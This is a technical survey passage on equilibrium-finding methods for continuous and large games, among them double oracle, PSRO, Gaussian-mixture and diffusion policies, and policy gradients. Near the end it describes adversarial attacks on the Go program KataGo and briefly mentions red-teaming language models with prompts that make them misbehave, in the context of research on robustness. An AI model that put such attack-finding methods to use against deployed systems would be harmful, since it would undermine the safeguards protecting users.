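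Wang and Chizat suggest finding initial strategies by sampling many points, adjusting only their weights, and averaging over time. Continuing to average once the points move would take too much memory, because 100 points over 100,000 steps produce ten million positions. Double oracle could also supply the initial strategies. In round 6 of the polynomial game, player 1 mixes 3/16 and 9/32, and a particle method could move both points to 1/5. The theorem would not cover this run, because player 2's equilibrium choices, −1 and 1, are at the ends of an interval.

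### Double oracle with a fixed number of strategies

Martin and Sandholm (2026), in *Incremental Multiple Oracle*, change double oracle itself in this direction. Each player keeps the same number of strategies throughout, and every iteration does two things:

1. It computes the payoffs between the current strategies and changes the probabilities slightly, in the direction that most reduces the gap within this small game.
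2. It moves the strategies that are currently the best responses a little way up their slopes in the full game.

The method therefore never solves a restricted game exactly or searches the whole strategy set. An earlier version, in *Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving* (Martin and Sandholm, 2024), can also move the other strategies, but gives more weight to those that perform better. This keeps strategies from becoming useless while still letting them specialise. If the payoff is discontinuous, the method can estimate the slope of a smoothed payoff from random perturbations.

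The number of strategies has to be large enough. Suppose both players pick a number from −1 to 1 and player 1 receives (x − y)². If player 1 has a single number, player 2 can simply move to it. With two, player 1 can mix −1 and 1 equally, and player 2 can do no better than 0, which concedes 1. Other games need more strategies than any fixed limit allows. In one of the test games, by Glicksberg and Gross, player 1 receives

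$$u(x,y)=\frac{(1+x)(1+y)(1-xy)}{(1+xy)^2}$$

for numbers between 0 and 1. Its only equilibrium spreads probability over the whole interval, so a fixed number of strategies leaves some error however long the method runs. Double oracle would keep adding strategies until the gap was below the tolerance.

Martin and Sandholm tested seven games, including Colonel Blotto and two auctions, with 16 runs per setting. With enough strategies, the method reached low exploitability, which they estimated on a fine grid. They did not compare it with double oracle or any other method. In the 2024 paper, they leave a convergence proof to future work.

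A general proof would need additional conditions, because all of a player's strategies can stop at a local optimum, as in the two-peak game. The amount of memory is fixed, but this is also true of the particle methods above.

### Randomized policy networks

A network can represent a mixed strategy without any list of points. The randomized policy networks that Martin and Sandholm introduced in 2023 take random noise as an extra input and output an action, so different noise values produce different actions. To train one without derivatives of the payoff, a user can change its weights θ at random and measure the result. If f(θ) is the average payoff, z is standard normal noise and σ is a small number, then the average of

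$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,f(\theta+\sigma z)\,z$$

is the slope of a smoothed version of f. This needs only a simulator and works even if the payoff jumps.

The payoff is generally not concave in the weights, so following this slope does not guarantee global convergence in general. The network also represents widely separated actions poorly, because it produces some actions between them, like the merged generators in the section on neural networks.

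### Mixtures of Gaussians

Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians*, solve this problem by having the network output several bell curves and the probability of choosing each. At every decision, the strategy is

$$\pi=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\mathcal N(\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)$$

The two players train against each other. One part of the training loss adjusts the probabilities w_k, and another adjusts the means and standard deviations. Each part raises the chance of choices that did better than expected and penalises distance from a reference strategy called the magnet. From time to time, the current strategy becomes the new magnet.

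The magnet prevents the circling described above. In the game u = xy, with the step size still 0.1, a pull of strength 2 towards the magnet makes the pair (x, y) converge to a fixed point. The pair's distance from that point falls by about 19 per cent per step. The fixed point is 0.89 times as far from the equilibrium as the magnet is. If the magnet is moved to the new fixed point each time the pair converges, 20 moves reduce its distance from the equilibrium to about a tenth of the original.

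The paper's two theorems cover only strategies with a single Gaussian. The first says that a strong enough pull makes training with exact gradients converge to a unique fixed point. The second applies when the payoff is concave for player 1 and convex for player 2. If both players use a fixed standard deviation σ and the method solves every magnet problem exactly, the sequence converges to a pair with a gap of at most

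$$\frac{M_1+M_2}{2}\,\sigma^2$$

where M₁ and M₂ bound the payoff's second derivatives in each player's action. With M₁ = M₂ = 4 and σ = 0.05, this is 0.01. But such games have pure equilibria, so neither theorem covers the games for which a player needs a mixture.

The experiments compared the new method with PSRO, randomized policy networks, neural fictitious self-play (which learns from past play) and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method with a single Gaussian. In Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and two versions of Blotto with several turns, the new method matched or beat PSRO's final strategies with 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples. Kubíček and colleagues also report that PSRO ended closer to equilibrium in some games, including the game by Glicksberg and Gross, because PSRO adds a Gaussian every round while the new method keeps K fixed. For the sequential games other than Kuhn poker,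 they estimated exploitability by training an opponent. The estimate was sometimes negative in Blotto, a sign that the search for a best response had failed.

The method also scaled to full two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. After four days of training, it won 13.5 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the program Slumbot over 900,000 hands, with a margin of error of 36.7, so the two were about even. Local best response, the limited poker search described earlier, also failed to exploit the strategy. It lost 1,623 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so this test gives little information about how exploitable the strategy is.

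### Diffusion policies

DiffNash represents each mixed strategy by a diffusion model, a network that starts with random noise and turns it into an action by removing the noise in many small steps. Such models can represent distributions with several separate peaks in many dimensions. In each iteration, player 1's new density should be

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(x)\propto\pi_{\text{old}}(x)\,e^{U(x,q)/\eta}$$

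where a smaller η gives larger changes. This is the multiplicative weights rule applied to a density. For example, if two actions are equally likely and earn 1 and 0, then with η = 0.5 the better one's probability rises to 0.88.

Nobody can sample from the new density directly, so Wang and colleagues sample from the old model, weight each action by e^(U(x, q)/η), and train the network on the weighted actions. They prove that a network that minimised the weighted training loss exactly would represent the new density. The training needs payoff values but not their slopes.

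Producing fresh actions is slow, so DiffNash also reuses old ones and corrects for how likely the current model is to choose them. It estimates the logarithm of this correction with a single call to the current network. In one test, reusing the opponent's actions cut network calls to about 66 per cent of the number needed without reuse. The correction is approximate. For example, if the true logarithm is 0 and the estimate is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the average correction is 1.54 instead of 1.

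The underlying rule converges on average under suitable conditions, but the trained networks have no such guarantee. Wang and colleagues tested the networks on two kinds of game. In the forest game, a defender places guards and an attacker chooses where to cut down trees, losing them if a guard is close enough to the path. In Blotto, each player divides an army among six or ten battlefields. They used two payoff rules for Blotto, which produce differently shaped equilibria. The table gives average gaps over five runs.

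| Game | DeepFP | Neural mirror descent | DiffFP | DiffNash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest 1, one guard | 245.8 | 216.6 | 493.0 | 79.5 |
| Forest 1, three guards | 373.3 | 314.5 | 741.3 | 122.1 |
| Forest 2, one guard | 330.3 | 313.7 | 357.8 | 264.4 |
| Forest 2, three guards | 687.4 | 500.1 | 821.6 | 300.7 |
| Forest 3, five guards | 565.7 | 761.1 | 800.9 | 528.2 |
| Forest 4, five guards | 776.6 | 1,140.9 | 822.7 | 622.6 |
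| Blotto, 6 fields, symmetric | 6.85 | 6.81 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Blotto, 6 fields, radial | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.04 | 0.50 |
| Blotto, 10 fields, symmetric | 9.53 | 7.23 | 1.51 | 1.72 |
| Blotto, 10 fields, radial | 0.70 | 0.79 | 1.45 | 0.53 |

DeepFP and DiffFP both use fictitious play, DeepFP with an ordinary neural network and DiffFP with a diffusion model. DiffFP improves actions by following the gradient of the payoff. In the forest game, this gradient is zero almost everywhere because moving a guard slightly usually catches nobody new.

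The paper's headline result is that DiffNash reduced the gap by 35.6 per cent in the forests and 24.7 per cent in Blotto, relative to the single baseline that did best across each kind of game. Relative to the best baseline for each individual game, the average reduction is 34 per cent in the forests but only 8 per cent in Blotto, where DiffFP had a smaller gap than DiffNash in both symmetric games. In Forest 3, the difference of 37 is much smaller than the margin of error of 143.

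The forest figures come from an evolutionary search with 50 candidates and 20 iterations, so the true gaps could be larger. The forest payoff also jumps when a guard comes just close enough to catch the attacker, so Glicksberg's theorem does not guarantee an equilibrium.

Wang and colleagues did not use double oracle as a baseline in these experiments. They used the method of Adam and colleagues to draw the target equilibrium for Blotto, and noted that it needs a tractable best-response oracle. They had such an oracle for symmetric Blotto, where they measured the final gaps with an exact search of a grid with spacing 1/1024. The results therefore do not show that a diffusion model is better than double oracle when such an oracle exists.

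### Choosing a method

None of these experiments shows an alternative beating double oracle with exact best responses. If an exact oracle is available and the restricted games are small enough to solve, double oracle is the better first choice. The table lists cases where another method may be worth trying.

| Method | Needs from the payoff | Guarantee | Memory | When to prefer it to double oracle |
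|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | Exact best responses | Global in continuous games | Every past response | Solving the restricted game takes too long |
| Noisy points | Slopes | Global but biased, for infinitely many points | Fixed | No oracle, few dimensions, and a rough answer is enough |
| Weighted points with Mirror Prox | Slopes that vary smoothly | Local, near a unique non-degenerate equilibrium | Fixed | A good approximation is available and needs refining |
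| Randomized policy networks | Values from a simulator | None in general | One network per player | No slopes, and the equilibrium has no widely separated actions |
| Incremental Multiple Oracle | Slopes, or values for a smoothed payoff | None proved | Fixed | No oracle, and a small support is enough |
| Mixtures of Gaussians | Values from a simulator | For one Gaussian only | One network per player | Games with many moves, when samples are expensive |
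| DiffNash | Values | None for trained networks | One network per player and a store of past actions | One-shot games with many dimensions and no usable oracle |

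## What experiments show about double oracle with learned strategies

In the earlier sections, double oracle with exact best responses brought the gap close to zero in several small games. The evidence is weaker when reinforcement learning supplies the responses, and its strength depends on how researchers measured the final gap. In games with tens of millions of infostates, software can now calculate the gap exactly in a minute or two. In larger games, researchers can train an exploiter, whose winnings give a lower bound on the gap. Many of the best-known successes are wins against other programs or people, which put no upper limit on the gap.

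Papers differ in which of these they call "exploitability". Sharma and colleagues, for example, define it using only deviations to policies already stored. By that definition, every exact equilibrium of a restricted game has zero exploitability, even if a policy outside that game could easily beat it.

### The early successes: poker, Stratego and StarCraft

Lanctot and colleagues tested PSRO on Leduc poker, a game with six cards and two rounds of betting, and calculated the gap exactly. They compared it with neural fictitious self-play, in which a network learns to imitate the average of a player's past best responses. PSRO reduced the gap faster at first but then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended with a smaller gap. Lanctot and colleagues attribute this to PSRO drawing one policy at the start of a game and keeping it, while the averaging network can learn separate probabilities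 for decisions deep in the game. PSRO won more against fixed opponents, including some near equilibrium. This first PSRO experiment was therefore better evidence that the method can beat particular opponents than that it reaches an equilibrium.

They also tested a parallel version that trains a fixed number of levels at once, each against a mixture of the levels below. On three maps of a laser tag game, agents that had learned together scored 34 to 72 per cent less when matched with agents from a separate run. Ten levels of the parallel method cut this loss to between 6 and 15 per cent. On the map with the largest loss, five levels did almost as well as ten. These figures measure how well an agent performs with agents it did not train with, but not how much an opponent trained to beat it could win.

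PSRO is slow because each response must finish training before the next can start. *Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) trains several responses at once, each against an equilibrium mixture of the policies below it in a queue. When the lowest policy still in training stops improving, the method freezes it and adds a new policy at the top. The lowest policy in training faces only frozen opponents, so the method keeps PSRO's guarantee. The policies above it start training early, against opponents that are still changing. On Leduc poker and random matrix games, exploitability fell faster with more parallel workers.

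Other shortcuts can lose the guarantee. Rectified PSRO trains each policy only against opponents that it beats or draws with. McAleer and colleagues give a counterexample that extends rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that beats each of the others by 2/5. Starting from rock, the method adds paper and scissors. Rock then trains against an equal mixture of rock and scissors, where rock earns 1/2 and the fourth move only 2/5. The same happens for paper and scissors, so the method stops without finding the fourth move. Each player could gain 2/5 against the final mixture by switching to the fourth move, so the gap is 4/5.

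Pipeline PSRO's best-known result is in Barrage Stratego, a variant of Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces. The game tree has about 10⁵⁰ nodes, and Pipeline PSRO beat every existing program. But those programs could not beat even intermediate human players, and beating them does not put an upper bound on the gap.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used reinforcement learning to train a league of agents to respond to one another. It reached Grandmaster level in 2019 and beat top human players. The league resembles PSRO, but McAleer and colleagues point out that it is not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. Zhang and Sandholm cite both Barrage Stratego and StarCraft as successes of the double oracle approach. They consider tens or hundreds of rounds enough in practice, but their standard is strong play rather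 than a small gap.

### Do real games have few effective strategies?

One explanation for these successes is that playing a real game well takes far fewer strategies than the game allows. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), by Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, describes a class of "games of skill" and counts chess, Go, StarCraft II and tic-tac-toe among them. The height of the spinning top represents skill, and its width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. Cycles are common at middling skill levels and rare at the highest. A population therefore needs many different strategies to get past the middle levels, but a strong final mixture may need only a few.

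Wang and colleagues ran experiments with exact best responses in Kuhn and Leduc poker. In Kuhn poker, the populations of virtual double oracle contained an exact or nearly exact equilibrium after about 20 oracle calls per player. In Leduc poker, the players have 936 infostates between them and at least two actions at each, which allows more than 10²⁸¹ pairs of complete plans. The larger population ended with only about 130 strategies.

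The evidence from larger games is less direct. Earlier we saw that an equilibrium of a table of 888 StarCraft agents uses only three of them. But this table is itself a restricted game, so an agent outside it might beat all three.

Double oracle can also take many iterations to find an equilibrium that uses few strategies. McAleer and colleagues prove that if the population of a symmetric game lacks some strategy from an equilibrium's support, then at least one missing support strategy does not lose to the restricted equilibrium. The full equilibrium averages at least zero against any opponent, and the support strategies already in the population average at most zero against the restricted equilibrium, so at least one missing strategy must average at least zero. However, the oracle returns whatever earns the most, which may be a different strategy. In the bigger-number game, the highest number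 beats every restricted equilibrium, but the oracle always returns the number one higher than the opponent's.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* shows that games with many moves contain extremely long cycles, which is a reason for caution. The number of iterations also depends on how an algorithm represents strategies. In Leduc poker, McAleer and colleagues found that XDO, which recombines the actions of stored policies, needed about a tenth as many iterations as PSRO. Many of the policies PSRO adds may therefore recombine behaviour from earlier ones.

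### An exact comparison with policy gradients

Almost all the early exact measurements used Leduc poker or games of similar size. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared PSRO with other methods on much larger games in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (ICLR 2026). They proposed that well-tuned policy gradient methods do at least as well as learning methods based on double oracle, fictitious play or counterfactual regret minimisation, which adjusts the action probabilities at each infostate to reduce regret.

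In a policy gradient method, a network plays against itself and raises the probability of actions that did better than expected. Without further precautions, it can circle the equilibrium, like the plain gradient steps in the previous section. Magnetic mirror descent, one of the methods tested, prevents this with two penalties. At each decision it looks for the new action probabilities that maximise

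$$\mathbb E_{A\sim\pi}[q(A)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

Here q(A) is the estimated value of action A, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The first penalty keeps the policy near a reference policy ρ, like the magnet in the previous section, and the second keeps it near the current policy π_t. Rudolph and colleagues observe that PPO has long had similar parts, a bonus for random play and a limit on the size of each update. They suspected that PPO had looked weak in earlier papers because the bonus was too small. Popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01, but Rudolph and colleagues got the best average results with values between 0.05 and 0.2.

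The five test games were Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 Hex in which players can't see their opponent's moves. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who chooses an occupied cell loses the turn instead of trying again. The games have between 6 and 27 million infostates. Rudolph and colleagues calculated exploitability exactly by using a sequence-form representation about 1,000 times smaller than the game tree and generating payoffs as needed instead of storing them.

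They compared seven methods:

- PSRO, based on double oracle
- neural fictitious self-play, based on fictitious play
- ESCHER, based on counterfactual regret minimisation
- R-NaD, a regularised method developed for Stratego
- PPO, PPG (a relative of PPO) and magnetic mirror descent, the three generic policy gradient methods

The study tried 50 random settings for each method and game, with three runs per setting, for a total of 5,250 runs. The best five settings were then repeated with ten new runs each, adding 1,750 runs, so that lucky runs in the first stage could not decide the result. Every run lasted ten million steps, and the study took more than 345,000 CPU-hours.

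The three generic policy gradient methods did best and were about equal. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER did badly throughout. PSRO did badly in three of the games, and in the ordinary version of Hex it found an equilibrium in some runs but not in others with the same settings. Direct matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking.

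The table shows how far PSRO was from equilibrium in the four board games. Rudolph and colleagues divide the exploitability gap by two, so the worst possible score is 1, which means that a best response wins every game in either role. The last two columns show results after 512 iterations for methods that store a full table of probabilities and use no neural network.

| Game | Infostates (millions) | PSRO, best tenth of settings | PSRO, median setting | Exact fictitious play | Discounted regret minimisation |
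|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 6.1 | 0.72 or less | 1.00 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 | 0.75 or less | 1.00 | 0.193 | 0.0010 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 | 0.79 or less | 0.99 | 0.102 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 | 0.80 or less | 0.99 | 0.287 | 0.0004 |

For comparison, magnetic mirror descent had an estimated exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex after the same number of steps. These estimates could be too low because they come from an approximate method, but the difference from PSRO is large.

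Dark Hex also directly tests whether a small equilibrium is easy to find. The first player has a single deterministic strategy that always wins, so an equilibrium needs only one strategy per player. The median PSRO setting still got the worst possible score.

### What the comparison leaves open

Each PSRO run had a fixed number of steps, so training each response for longer left fewer rounds. If a game lasts about ten moves, ten million steps are about a million games. That allows at most 500 rounds with 1,000 training games per response, but only three with 160,000. When Rudolph and colleagues raised the range of training games from 125–8,000 to 2,500–160,000, PSRO's results got worse. Having too few rounds is a likely reason, but the study did not test this separately.

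Double oracle with exact best responses has not been tested on the same games. Testing it would show how much of PSRO's poor performance comes from weak training and how much from the number of rounds double oracle needs. The software that Rudolph and colleagues released can compute a best response in these games in under a minute, so 200 rounds of best responses would take a few hours. Exact fictitious play still had a substantial gap in three of the games after 512 iterations, so exact best responses alone do not make a response-based method fast.

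Rudolph and colleagues list other limits. They tested only the original PSRO, although dozens of variants exist, and four of their five games are similar. In preliminary tests, every method was still improving after ten million steps. They tried the same number of randomly chosen settings for each method, but good settings for PSRO may lie outside the range they searched. They started the policy gradient methods with a randomness bonus value already known to work well in such games, but took many of PSRO's starting values from software examples, some written for Leduc poker. They therefore present their hypothesis as supported but not established.

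This result is consistent with the convergence theorems, which assume exact responses and set no limit on running time. But it means PSRO is a poor default for large games with hidden information when the training budget is limited. It is better to try a well-tuned policy gradient method first and measure the gap.

Later theory has also removed one of the objections to policy gradients, that they had no convergence guarantee in such games. *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (2025) proves convergence for a regularised version in which the players update alternately. The proof covers, among other cases, a policy whose parameters are the action probabilities themselves, which is much simpler than a neural network.

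### Newer PSRO results

Recent work on PSRO has mostly tested improved versions against other versions, so it does not show how PSRO compares with policy gradient methods. Zhang and colleagues report that Global PSRO ended with lower exploitability than the variants they compared it with. They tested it on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice with one three-sided die, and Goofspiel (a bidding card game) with 5 and 13 cards.

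Other studies isolate one part of the method by keeping the oracle exact. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrites the rule that chooses the mixture to train against. After 100 PSRO iterations, the resulting rule matched or beat the standard ones, and it clearly beat them in Liar's Dice with six-sided dice. This shows that the choice of mixture matters, but it doesn't show how the rule would perform with trained responses.

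*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) studies how to fill the payoff table with fewer simulations. Each method it tests can simulate only 5 per cent of the payoffs each time it builds a table, and must estimate the rest. After twelve iterations on a synthetic game with 21 strategies per player, the paper's method had an exploitability of 0.024, compared with 0.091 for an earlier method and 0.113 for choosing entries uniformly. On a Colonel Blotto game the figures were 0.082, 0.222 and 0.293. All these figures are exact averages over 16 runs. However, a linear program could solve a 21 × 21 game at once if all the payoffs were known, so the result is mainly about saving simulations and gives little evidence about finding strategies in a large space.

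A network in PSRO trains against a limited sample of opponents. To imitate this, Wang and colleagues drew ten strategies from the opponent's mixture and computed an exact best response to that sample rather than to the full mixture. In Leduc poker and four-card Goofspiel, virtual double oracle then did worse than online double oracle, as it also did with the randomly altered responses described earlier. Methods may therefore rank differently with trained responses than with exact ones.

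Policy gradient researchers have begun to use the new exact measurements. *NashPG* (2025) calculates exploitability exactly in Kuhn and Leduc poker and in the abrupt versions of Dark Hex and phantom tic-tac-toe. In larger games, it trains a PPO exploiter from scratch at each checkpoint and also plays the methods against each other. This combination is sensible because exact calculation in the smaller games can reveal errors that a weak exploiter would miss.

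### Go: a superhuman program with a large gap

The strongest evidence that a strategy can beat experts and still have a large gap comes from Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and chooses moves by searching ahead with a neural network. It reaches superhuman play with 64 "visits", a measure of how much it searches before each move.

In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary won 97 per cent of games against a version that used 4,096 visits, although it loses to amateur players. It gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures the ring.

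*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was already in use: KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to the program's training, and Tseng and colleagues attacked two of the resulting versions. For the second, they ran nine rounds of attack and retraining themselves. For the third, they trained a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer.

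The table converts the adversaries' win rates to the scale used above, where 1 is the worst possible score. If players alternate colours, a copy of the program would win half the games, so a win rate of w means exploitability is at least 2w − 1. A rate below 50 per cent gives only the trivial bound of zero.

| Defended program | Adversary | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate | Exploitability at least |
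|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | original | 4,096 | 97% | 0.94 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | new type of attack | 512 | 91% | 0.82 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 0.30 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 0.12 |
| After nine rounds | ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 0 |
| After nine rounds | newly trained | 512 | 81% | 0.62 |
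| After nine rounds | newly trained | 4,096 | 4% | 0 |
| Vision transformer | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 0.56 |

All three defended programs were still beatable. The new type of attack on the December 2023 version leads KataGo to give away two stones and then exploits a rule against repeating positions. Training the attack took 6 per cent as much computation as training that version of KataGo. The vision transformer result rules out the most obvious explanation, that the weakness came from the convolutional networks used by earlier Go programs.

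### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

The repeated defence is the closest of these experiments to double oracle. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained the program against the latest adversary until its win rate stopped rising, then trained the adversary against the new program. With moderate search, each program beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95 per cent of games. Someone who tested only against known attacks would have concluded that the defence worked.

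The final program, using 512 visits, then lost 81 per cent of games to an adversary trained separately with less than 5 per cent of the program's computation. This adversary was trained without access to any of the intermediate programs, but it found another form of the ring attack. When the program's search was increased to 4,096 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 4 per cent.

The ninth adversary remained more effective against heavy search, winning 42 per cent of games even when the program used 65,536 visits. This win rate does not prove that the program is exploitable, but it is a poor result for the defence, because the adversary wins by a trick that humans can learn to avoid. When the program searched less, the adversary won about 90 per cent of games, which does prove that the program was highly exploitable at that setting.

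A failed search for an adversary can make a defence look robust. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries had fairly low win rates against the programs they were trained to beat. If the researchers had stopped after one of those rounds, the defence would have seemed successful. But the ninth adversary beat those programs too, even when the programs searched a lot. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in local optima, as gradient ascent did in the two-peak game from the section on inexact best responses.

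The procedure differs from double oracle in several ways:

- It retrains one program instead of keeping all the earlier ones in a population, and the final program plays alone.
- It never solves a restricted game. In each round, 18 per cent of the program's training games are against the latest adversary and the rest are against itself, although results from earlier rounds remain in its training data.
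- Each adversary trains against the latest program, not against an equilibrium mixture of programs.
- Each new adversary starts from the previous one, which makes it more likely to repeat the same type of attack.

The experiment therefore does not test double oracle's convergence. But keeping a population would not have been enough by itself, because the ninth adversary could beat every program from the earlier rounds and so would also win a substantial share of games against any random mixture of them. Double oracle would have had to continue and find better programs.

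The main obstacle to continuing was the computation needed to find attacks, which was 18 times that needed for the defences. The program could usually learn to resist a fixed attack with little computation. Tseng and colleagues suggest faster ways of finding varied attacks, and name PSRO as another possible route to robustness, but they did not test it.

### Robust agents and fresh adversaries

Researchers now use double oracle and related methods for many practical tasks. Rudolph and colleagues list network security, aerial combat, racing and red-teaming of language models, which means searching for prompts that make a model misbehave. If a prompt attack fails against a retrained language model, this is weak evidence that the model is robust because, as in Go, the model may have learned to resist only the attacks used in training.

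*Reinforcement Learning* reports a direct test of PSRO against fresh adversaries in a fighting game. Exploiters won about 94 per cent of bouts against league agents, and PSRO agents did little better. Exploiters won 97 per cent of bouts when the PSRO agent played on one side of the arena and 88 per cent when it played on the other, averaged over three runs. An agent trained without a learning opponent was easier to exploit than almost all the agents from two-player methods, so population training did help somewhat. But the exploiters' high success rates show that none of the agents was close to equilibrium.
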